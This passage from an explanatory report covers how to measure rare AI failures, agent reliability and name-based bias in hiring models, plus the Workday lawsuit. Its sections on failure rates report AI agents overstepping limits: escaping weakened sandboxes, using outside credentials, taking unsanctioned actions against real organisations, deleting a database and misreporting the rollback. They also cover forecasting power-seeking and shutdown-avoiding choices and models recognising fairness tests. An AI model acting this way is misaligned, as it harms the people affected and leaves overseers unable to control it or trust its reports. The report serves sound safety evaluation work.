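| 100 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 1 in 178 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 1 in 49 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.27 | 1 in 18 |

If the tester had sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries, the model would very probably never have given the harmful answer. But the forecast implies that among a million queries, at least one is likely to produce it about once in every 18 attempts.

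Besides the risk from the worst query, Jones and colleagues forecast the share of queries above a chosen danger level and the chance that at least one answer in the whole deployment is harmful. This chance can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, the model will produce ten harmful answers on average and will almost certainly produce at least one.

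### How accurate the forecasts are

In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues used a language model to write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. Because they had measured every query, they could forecast from a small sample and check the result against a much larger sample. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

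Across all the sample sizes tried, some as small as 100 queries, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 3,000. These misses mostly involved tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error was less than two percentage points. Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous mistake for a developer, and these were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

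Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other wording of the same instructions. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers to each query and counting any answer that contained a key term. Their predictions were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce such an answer more than half the time.

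They also forecast how often different system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, would lead it to choose a misaligned action in multiple-choice questions. These actions included gaining power and avoiding shutdown. The average error was 5 percentage points. Developers most need a forecast when no prompt in the test has made the misaligned choice more likely than not. In those cases the error was 14 points, only slightly better than the simpler method's 18.

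All of these results depend on the test queries and the real ones coming from the same distribution. A developer can approximate that distribution by sampling past conversations or running a small public trial. The assumption fails when attackers adapt to the model's refusals or when people find new uses for the product. The experiments also extended the line by at most a factor of 1,000, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones requires a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold that far, but they lacked the resources to check.

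The frequency of erratic failures is also hard to estimate because the tester has to name the behaviour in advance. Nobody would have measured the probability that Replit's agent would delete Lemkin's database and then give a false account of the rollback. A tester could, however, measure how often an agent runs any destructive command without permission. A broad description like this lets testers count some failures that seem unforeseeable, but it gives little idea of how much damage each one will do.

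### Measuring small probabilities with fewer samples

The second step of the method requires many samples, because a query with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 produces the bad behaviour on average once in 10,000 samples, and a test may include thousands of such queries.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed how much a single sample can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Llama looked no worse than Qwen2.5 7B with few samples per request, but worse after 1,000.

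These percentages depend on another AI model that judged which answers were harmful. If that judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if the tested model never gave a harmful answer. The judge's error rate therefore limits how small a probability this method can measure.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to reduce the number of samples they needed. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then sampled from the altered model. To correct for the alteration, they weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. For example, suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 50% in the altered model and 0.01% in the original. In 500 samples it appears about 250 times, each with a weight of 0.0002. The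 weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 0.01%. Without the alteration, 500 samples would probably not have included any harmful answers.

The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor predictor for another. A developer still needs many queries and an extrapolation like that of Jones and colleagues. Angell and colleagues could accurately predict both average and worst-case harm on untested queries when they combined their estimates with extreme value theory.

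Their approach requires access to the model's activations, which outside auditors of commercial models rarely have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) offers a method that requires only sending prompts and reading the answers. It estimates how often a behaviour occurs across a precisely defined distribution of prompts. Ordinary red-teaming, in which testers search for prompts that break a model, can prove that a failure is possible but not show how often users will run into it.

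*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) proposes a way to choose which prompts to rerun after a quick first test. The method ranks prompts by their early results and by what they have in common with other prompts, so that testers with a limited budget can find more hidden failures to fix. But here too, the failure rate among prompts chosen for looking suspicious would overstate the rate among ordinary ones.

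Another approach is to change the system so that its failures are easier to forecast. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), researchers repeatedly split an agent's training tasks into a small set and a large one, and trained the agent so that the small set better predicted its worst result on the large one. This could help an operator decide whether to deploy an agent, although an easily forecast worst case may still be bad.

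### Measuring the reliability of agents

Failures don't have to be rare to be hard to predict. An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts at a task will probably fail at least once in a week of daily use. Rabanser and colleagues, in the study that found agents inconsistent on repeat runs, divide reliability into four dimensions and measure them with twelve metrics:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs of a task give the same result, through similar actions and at a similar cost.
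- Robustness is whether performance holds up when tools fail, data formats change or a user rewords the instruction.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and is higher for its successes than for its failures.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks rules, such as a ban on unauthorised changes, and how severe the violations are.

If an agent's success rate is p, the variance of its pass/fail results is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Outcome consistency is 1 minus the ratio of this variance to its maximum. This equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), or (2p − 1)². Another measure, often written pass^k, is the chance that the agent succeeds k times in a row, which is pᵏ if the runs are independent.

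| Success rate on one task | Outcome consistency | Chance of eight successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 10% | 0.64 | almost 0% |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.4% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 43% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 92% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 100% |

An agent that always fails gets the same consistency score as one that always succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues designed the measure this way to separate consistency from ability, but a buyer who sees only this score could mistake a useless agent for a dependable one. The chance of eight successes in a row doesn't have this problem. It also reveals unreliability that more lenient measures miss. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight attempts, but it has less than an even chance of succeeding in all eight.

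Together, the two measures can show whether failures are erratic. Two agents can both be right 90% of the time, one because it always fails the same tenth of its tasks, the other because it fails each task on 10% of runs. The first has an outcome consistency of 1.00 and, averaged over the tasks, a 90% chance of eight successes in a row. For the second, the figures are 0.64 and 43%. An operator could avoid the first agent's failures by not giving it the tasks it fails, but the second agent can fail any task.

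### Small gains in two years

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from early 2024 to mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from tau-bench. Tau-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but an earlier review had found errors in the other 24. Besides running each task five times, the researchers wrote five rewordings of every instruction and made the tools fail with a probability of 20%.

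Overall reliability improved only slightly over those 24 months, while accuracy rose much faster. Reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and almost not at all on GAIA. Calibration improved most clearly, while consistency stayed low. Most models handled tool failures well. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, which makes it harder for an auditor to check whether an agent followed the right procedure. Their costs also varied widely, especially on GAIA.

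Consistency may have failed to improve partly because agents have become more capable. If an agent's success rate on a hard task rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency falls from 0.64 to zero, even though it has become more useful. This could also help explain why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, since a model that cannot do a task fails it every time. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Both explanations could be true, and comparing success rates task by task would help show how much each contributes.

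Five runs also make agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a true success rate of one half should have a consistency score of zero, but its score over five runs will average 0.2 because its observed success rate will differ from one half by luck. An agent that passes a task in all five runs could still fail it 45% of the time. That figure comes from an exact calculation, since the rule of three is too rough for so few runs.

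The most recent models broke far fewer rules in the customer-service tasks. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall score because an average can hide rare, severe failures. Their test was also too small to measure such failures. They ran each of the 26 tasks five times, and a model with no severe violations in those 130 runs could still have a true rate of about 2.3%. The uncertainty is even larger because the runs cover only 26 different situations.

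### Rates for one severe failure: leaving the sandbox

Developers can measure a severe failure without waiting for millions of ordinary tasks by creating situations that make it more likely. Many agents work inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks they can reach. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the earlier Mythos 5 in 39% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

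The fall from 39% to 3.1% is too large to be chance, even in a test with only a hundred scenarios per model. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% means very little, because confirming it would take tens of thousands of scenarios.

None of these figures is the rate at which the models leave their sandboxes in ordinary work, because most real tasks don't offer the same opportunity. If one real task in 10,000 does, a rate of 3.1% would mean about three incidents per million tasks, and a rate of 39% would mean 39. The test doesn't measure how common these opportunities are, so an operator has to estimate that by checking how often its own sandboxes have such weaknesses.

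Rates also depend on what counts as a failure. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, describe an Anthropic evaluation that gives models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes and places something useful outside. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but they went on to behave in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models did. Counting every step outside would therefore give a much higher rate than counting only misaligned behaviour. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) addresses the same problem in chat models by calculating expected failures under three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, while the broadest counts any answer that is harmful, is not a refusal, or is gibberish.

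Models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, so failure rates measured in tests are hard to apply to real use. cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic has published little about the size or direction of this effect.

Tests with real internet access have also produced high rates, but from small samples. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking exercise. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards used on Anthropic's general-release models. Nine in 43 is 21%, but if the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions could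 be from about 11% to 35%.

A count of incidents can also give very different rates depending on what it is divided by. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during evaluations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. The company found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, a rate of one in 47,000. It later found a fourth and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, which turned up no others of similar severity. Four cases in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about one in 120 million.

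To estimate the chance that Claude will break into a real system when it has the opportunity, the denominator should be the number of runs in which it could actually have done the damage. Neither figure uses that denominator. The wider search included many transcripts from work unrelated to hacking, and even the narrower one covered runs in which Claude only might have had internet access. Pan and colleagues see this as a general problem with AI incident records, which rarely include how much a system was used. They recommend publishing the number of deployed systems, hours of work or tool calls alongside the incidents. The deleted databases at Replit and elsewhere show that such failures can happen, but without these figures we can't estimate how often.

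Even a well-measured rate soon goes out of date. Pan and colleagues argue that reliability evidence holds only while the system and its conditions stay materially the same, so a new model, prompt or tool requires retesting whatever it affects. The rate at which the model used outside credentials or files fell by more than 90% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, and a later change could raise it. A developer that updates its agent every few weeks may never collect 3 million tests without a failure on a single version.

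## Measuring a tilt in a model's decisions

A tilt in a hiring tool is visible only across many decisions, so auditors look for it with a paired audit. They submit many pairs of applications that are identical except for one trait, such as the applicant's name, and count how often the decisions differ.

Economists used this method on human recruiters long before anyone tried it on language models. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and reported in 2004 that résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. In 2022 Kline, Rose and Walters published a larger study that sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 firms. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used the same design to test language models instead of human recruiters.

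### Counting the pairs that disagree

Gao and colleagues started from about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the US and built four pairs of candidate profiles for each. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. The researchers showed the model one profile at a time and told it to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. They tested 14 models this way and obtained 24,024 complete pairs for each.

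In about 94% of pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo gave both profiles the same answer, which reveals nothing about the effect of the name. The other 1,396 pairs were discordant, meaning that one profile got a "yes" and the other a "no". Only the White-named profile advanced in 953 of them, and only the Black-named profile in 443. The difference divided by the total number of pairs is the gap in callback rates:

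(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

If names made no consistent difference, the discordant pairs would split like coin tosses, with about 698 each way and a standard deviation of about 19. A count of 953 is more than 13 standard deviations above that. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes/no answers, combines the two counts, b and c, into one number:

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

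Without a tilt, this number would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. A value of 186 leaves practically no doubt that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names in this experiment. Four pairs shared each job advertisement, so they were not fully independent, but the result held when Gao and colleagues allowed for that.

The decisions differed in 5.8% of pairs, which is larger than the gap. Nearly two-thirds of those differences cancelled out because some favoured one group and some the other. A company that looks only at the gap will miss the differences that cancelled out, but an applicant who lost an interview because of a name has the same complaint whichever group the model favours on average.

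How much a gap matters also depends on how many people the recruiter accepts. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of profiles, so White-named candidates received only about 2% more callbacks than Black-named candidates, although Black-named candidates received about a quarter more rejections. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, a gap of 3.2 percentage points meant 50% more callbacks, because employers called back so few people. Gao and colleagues write that GPT-3.5-turbo reproduces the human gap, which is true in percentage points, but an applicant's odds of a callback were very different.

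### Why no single user could notice

Recruiters see many decisions, but these concern people with different qualifications, so recruiters never see a matched pair. Even an auditor with matched pairs needs a great many of them. The number is roughly

7.85 × d / g²

where d is the share of pairs that are discordant and g is the gap. The factor 7.85 gives the audit an 80% chance of finding the gap at the usual 5% significance level. The table uses GPT-3.5-turbo's discordance rate of 5.81%.

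| Gap in callback rates | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,140 |
| 1 point | 4,560 |
| 0.5 points | 18,200 |
| 0.1 points | 456,000 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many test cases. Most auditors could not detect a gap of a tenth of a percentage point, but among ten million applicants from the less favoured group, it would mean 10,000 fewer interviews.

### The tilt changed direction

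GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from 2023 in the study, and the only one that favoured White names or men. The table gives its results beside those of six later models. Positive numbers mean the model favoured White or male names, and negative numbers mean it favoured Black or female names.

| Model | Released | Race gap, points | Gender gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
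| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results would not be significant under a stricter threshold that accounts for testing 14 models. On gender, ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women and two showed no gap.

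Gao and colleagues suggest that companies' adjustments to their models after initial training first overcorrected the old tilt and then brought the models closer to neutral. The OpenAI models fit this account, but GLM-5.1, the newest model in the study, does not, since it has one of the largest gaps in favour of Black names. The researchers also did not compare any model before and after the adjustments, and a single 2023 model is weak evidence for a claim about a whole generation.

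A harm can be systematic even if its direction changes with the next release, because the errors only have to lean the same way across the many cases that one model decides. Every employer that used GPT-3.5-turbo in this way would have had the same tilt in its decisions. Averaging that tilt with those of later models would bring the figure nearer to zero, but an advantage for a different applicant in 2026 does not compensate someone who lost an interview in 2023.

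An audit result therefore applies only to the model version tested. An employer that had responded to the 2023 finding by permanently raising Black applicants' callback rate by 2.12 points would, after switching to GPT-4o-mini, have widened a gap in their favour from 0.61 points to 2.73.

### Other audits give other answers

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found much less evidence of a tilt. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups stayed significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In yes/no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White names averaged 0.2 points across the models, with a margin of error small enough to rule out an average gap of a full point in either direction. But their hiring test used only 12 basic résumés,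 and an average over five models can hide a tilt in one of them.

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested how four open-weight models assessed 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India. It found no overall difference between surnames from the Scheduled Castes and Tribes, which have constitutional protection, and other surnames. In a parallel test of names common in the US, three models again showed no significant differences between groups, but the fourth, Nemotron-3-Ultra, showed 29 significant differences. It gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

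Several other studies found gaps in favour of women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes such gaps as widespread, but notes a contrasting experiment in which ChatGPT's assessments reproduced the masculine wording of some job advertisements. The direction of the gap may therefore depend on the job and on how the employer describes it.

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, gave nine models pairs of equally qualified candidates. When the models had to choose, they picked White men least often, though GPT-5 picked the groups at nearly equal rates. For a business job that required German, the differences shrank or reversed. When one candidate was clearly better qualified, the models' mistakes favoured the different groups at similar rates. This suggests that the tilt mainly affects choices between equally qualified candidates,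 so it matters most in competitive jobs where many applicants have similar qualifications.

Those models also made many errors that had nothing to do with race or sex. When two candidates differed by a single relevant qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better one in 87% to 93% of pairs and GPT-4o-mini in only 50% to 59%. Most failures were refusals to choose. An employer may lose more good hires to errors of this kind than to a tilt of one or two points, even if the errors do not fall on any one group.

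Looking at race and gender separately can miss a tilt that affects one combination of the two. Suppose a tool passes 50% of White men, 52% of White women, 47% of Black men and 55% of Black women, with equal numbers in each group. White and Black applicants both average 51%, so an audit of race alone shows no gap, even though Black men do worse than everyone else. These numbers are invented, but *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a real study with a similar pattern, in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men.

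Short, artificial prompts may also understate a model's tilt. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic context to the prompts produced gaps of up to 12 points in interview rates, favouring Black and female candidates. The largest of these gaps is about four times the largest race gap Gao and colleagues found.

### Yes/no answers, scores and rankings

Some of this disagreement comes from whether an audit looks at scores or yes/no decisions. Suppose a tool scores applicants out of 100 and takes one point off for everyone in a certain group. If 3% of that group would otherwise score exactly the pass mark, the group's pass rate falls by three percentage points. If almost nobody scores near the pass mark, a yes/no audit will find nothing, even though the scores clearly show the tilt.

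Yes/no decisions can hide even large differences in a model's scores. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, the average score from the model MiniMax-M3 fell from 72 to 59.5. When they added three desirable ones instead, it rose to 81.2. The model shortlisted every version every time. An auditor who saw only those decisions could not have detected it if the candidate's name had changed the score by 20 points.

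A different problem with scores is that the same number can mean different things from different models. The score that best separated "shortlist" from "reject" was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for two of the other models. An employer that changed models and kept its old pass mark could accept far more or far fewer people.

When a model compares or ranks candidates, the order in which they are listed can also affect the result. All four models in Roy and colleagues' study picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models favored first-listed candidates instead, by about a tenth of a place in a list of four. That effect was about as large as, or larger than, any effect of race they measured in rankings. Position adds only random error if an employer shuffles the list, but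 an alphabetical list helps or hurts the same surnames every time.

Ranking also makes an audit easy to recognise. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of an application that differed only in the name, or only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and the models always ranked them equal. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. We can therefore learn little from these ties about how the models would treat real candidates, who never have identical résumés. To address this, Vohra and Ravikiran also mixed candidates of different quality and balanced the names across them.

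Vohra and Ravikiran designed their study to check a finding from *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a test of how models share out charitable aid. The same models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but ranked some of those groups lower when they compared requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this reversal in hiring, lending or triage. Their measurements were precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one in the charity test for hiring, but not for lending or triage.

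A model that favours women for interviews may still favour men on pay. Keita and colleagues turned 2,484 anonymised résumés into male and female versions for six ethnic groups and asked five models to estimate a salary, in the role of either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1% to 2.8%. As an ordinary recruiter, GPT-4o-mini estimated salaries that were $899 higher on average for men. Yet Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini gave women more callbacks.

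The two results do not directly contradict each other, because Keita and colleagues changed more than the names. The men's versions used phrases such as "technical lead" and the women's "people manager". In a smaller test with the same phrases in both versions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models for the ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four for the senior expert. Where the effect was detectable, it explained about a third to three-fifths of the original gap. An employer's model could therefore invite more women to interview but suggest lower pay for them, and an audit of the interviews alone would not reveal the lower pay.

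### How random variation hides or imitates a tilt

Suppose GPT-3.5-turbo had been less consistent, and random variation had added another 5,000 discordant pairs, split evenly. The extra pairs would cancel out, so the gap would still be 2.12 points and the tilt would do the same harm, but it would be harder to detect. In an audit of 1,000 pairs, McNemar's statistic would typically drop from about 7, which is significant, to about 1.5, which is not.

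The share of discordant pairs varies widely between real models. In Gao and colleagues' study, it was 2.3% for Gemma-4-31B and 15.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. By the formula above, finding a one-point gap would take about 1,800 pairs with the first model and 11,900 with the second. An auditor who uses the same number of pairs for every model is more likely to miss a gap in an erratic one.

Variation can also look like discrimination. After Roy and colleagues removed two qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, GPT-OSS-120B scored it 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy. The researchers class Nadar, but not Duraisamy, as a Scheduled Caste or Tribe surname. They found similar gaps in the opposite direction and no significant difference overall, but anyone who saw only this pair would suspect caste bias. With many names, jobs and models, someone who looks for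 a striking pair will nearly always find one.

The same problem affects whole comparisons between groups. If 36 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 84%, so Vohra and Ravikiran corrected for the number of tests. They also caught a mistake in one of their own checks, in which rewording the instructions seemed to produce a large penalty for Black names, of 0.32 on the rating scale. The Black names in that subset were attached to weaker applications, and the effect shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared the same applications.

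Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, studied a case where a candidate's name changes decisions without favouring any group. Four models wrote nearly a million short summaries of invented résumés. Each résumé appeared under eight names, one for every combination of four ethnic groups and two sexes. Two models then rated how well the candidates fitted the job, from 1 to 10.

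When those judges read the original résumés, they consistently scored some groups higher than others. When they read only the sentence of the summary that evaluated the candidate, the differences between groups almost disappeared, so the system would have passed an audit of group averages. But the scores for the same candidate under different names spread further apart. With a pass mark of 6, the share of name pairs that led to different decisions rose from 5.6% to 8.8% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and from 2.9% to 10.2% with Gemma.

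Much of the instability had little to do with the names. Nghiem and colleagues also ran each request twice with the same name. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name greatly changed the tone of the evaluation, rerunning the request with the same name did too. An auditor who counts discordant pairs without reruns will blame the name for differences that would have occurred anyway. Gao and colleagues asked about each profile once, at the setting that makes answers most repeatable, though not always identical. The gaps they found are sound, but nobody can tell how many of their discordant pairs were due to the names.

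### Why one number cannot settle fairness

A paired audit only tests whether a tool treats identical candidates differently. Auditors can also compare how real applicants fare, usually by the four-fifths rule in the US. If a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate, the tool's effect may be unlawful. GPT-3.5-turbo would pass this test easily, since it advanced Black-named profiles at about 98% of the rate for White-named ones.

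A tool can also do well in a paired audit and badly under the four-fifths rule. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) removed names and other personal details from about 10,000 real applications before models scored them, so changing an applicant's name could not have changed the score. GPT-4o still put 77% of Asian applicants but only 59% of Native American applicants in the upper part of the score range, a ratio of 0.77. For nine general-purpose models, the lowest ratio between racial groups ranged from 0.64 to 0.81.

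The cause could be real differences in experience or clues in the text that stand in for race, and the ratio doesn't show which. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and its product did best in the comparison, with a ratio of 0.96. They judged accuracy by whether a candidate had gone on to an interview, an offer or a job. Castleman and colleagues object to this kind of measure because the employers who made those decisions may have been biased.

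Some measures of fairness conflict even with a perfect record of who was suitable. For example, a tool might screen 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. Half of group A is suitable for the job, but only a fifth of group B is.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Suitable applicants who pass | 400 | 160 |
| Unsuitable applicants | 500 | 800 |
| Unsuitable applicants who pass | 100 | 40 |
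| Predictive value (share of those passed who are suitable) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Miss rate (share of suitable applicants rejected) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| False-alarm rate (share of unsuitable applicants passed) | 20% | 5% |
| Share of all applicants who pass | 50% | 20% |

Applicants who pass are equally likely to be suitable in both groups, and suitable applicants have the same chance of passing. But an unsuitable applicant from group A is four times as likely to pass as one from group B. The tool also fails the four-fifths rule, because group B's pass rate of 20% is only two-fifths of group A's 50%.

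No better design could avoid this while keeping the other two measures fixed. If p is the base rate, meaning the share of a group that is suitable, then

false-alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − predictive value) / predictive value × (1 − miss rate)

With a predictive value of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2, the last two terms multiply to 0.2. The first term is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, which gives false-alarm rates of 20% and 5%. To bring group A's rate down to 5% without missing more suitable people, the tool would have to pass only 25 of that group's unsuitable applicants. Its predictive value would then be 94% for group A and 80% for group B, so a pass would no longer mean the same thing in both groups.

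Alexandra Chouldechova set out this relation in work on scores that predict whether defendants will reoffend, where a false alarm can keep someone in jail. At about the same time, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for risk scores. They considered three conditions: a given score means the same probability in every group, the average score among people who turn out positive is the same in every group, and the average score among people who turn out negative is the same in every group. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

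A company can therefore truthfully call its tool fair by one measure while its critics truthfully call it unfair by another, and choosing between the measures means deciding who should bear the errors. This conflict does not excuse a tilt in a paired audit, where both candidates have the same qualifications and base rates are irrelevant.

### The Workday case

The main legal test of such claims is *Mobley v. Workday*, which job applicants brought in federal court in California in 2023. Workday sells software that employers use to handle applications. The plaintiffs allege that it discriminated by race, sex, age and disability. The court has not ruled on whether it did.

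Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report, covers Judge Rita Lin's ruling of 22 June 2026, which let most of the newer claims proceed. Lin decided that California's law can protect applicants in other states because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software uses "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in employment, to screen people out, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday called the allegations false and said its tools assess only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

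On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to stop the applicants from suing as a group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which summarises the two filings, the company says the proposed classes would include millions of people. Workday also wants to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age-discrimination claim. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

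Much of the argument is about measurement. Members of the age group must show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, and Workday says that most have no evidence of this. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections and did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not record it. Workday also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

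That last argument is weaker than it sounds, because a small tilt leaves most people's experience unchanged. GPT-3.5-turbo, for example, gave the same answer in 94% of pairs but still clearly favoured White names. Rejection rates by group, with and without the feature, or a paired audit of the features themselves would be much better evidence. The academic audits don't provide this evidence because they tested general-purpose models, not Workday's software.

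One audit might not be enough either. Workday says two companies built the three disputed features using different data, and each customer sets them up differently. More than 11,500 organisations use its software, so a tilt in one feature could recur at many employers, though the size of the tilt might differ between them. Workday also says recruiters make the final decisions, but that would limit the harm only if they don't simply follow the software's advice.

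## Measuring influence on what people believe and decide

An AI system can do systematic harm by changing what people believe or choose, even if it makes no decisions itself. When someone doesn't notice such a change, it is opaque influence. To measure it, researchers have to study people as well as the model, and they can't repeat a test on a person from the same starting point, as they can by rerunning a prompt.

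### Biased advice compared with noisy advice

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, compared consistent and random errors directly. They showed 120 people clouds of moving dots for one second each and asked what percentage of the dots moved from left to right. Participants did 30 trials alone, then 30 with each of three algorithms, in an order that varied from person to person:

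- The accurate algorithm always gave the correct percentage.
- The biased algorithm gave answers that were 25 points too high on average.
- The noisy algorithm added a random error to the correct percentage, with a standard deviation of 30 points.

Random errors with that standard deviation have an average size of about 24 points, so the biased and noisy algorithms were about equally wrong. On each trial, participants gave their own estimate before they saw the algorithm's answer, so the algorithm could affect their estimates only through what they had learned on earlier trials.

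| Condition | Average bias in people's own estimates, points | Average size of their errors, points |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.62 | 15.03 |
| With the accurate algorithm | 1.26 | 13.48 |
| With the noisy algorithm | 1.15 | 14.36 |
| With the biased algorithm | 2.66 | 14.73 |

Only the biased algorithm made people's estimates significantly more biased than at the start. The difference between the biased and noisy algorithms was also significant. But people's errors were no larger on average with the biased algorithm than when they worked alone, so an evaluator who measured only accuracy would have found no harm.

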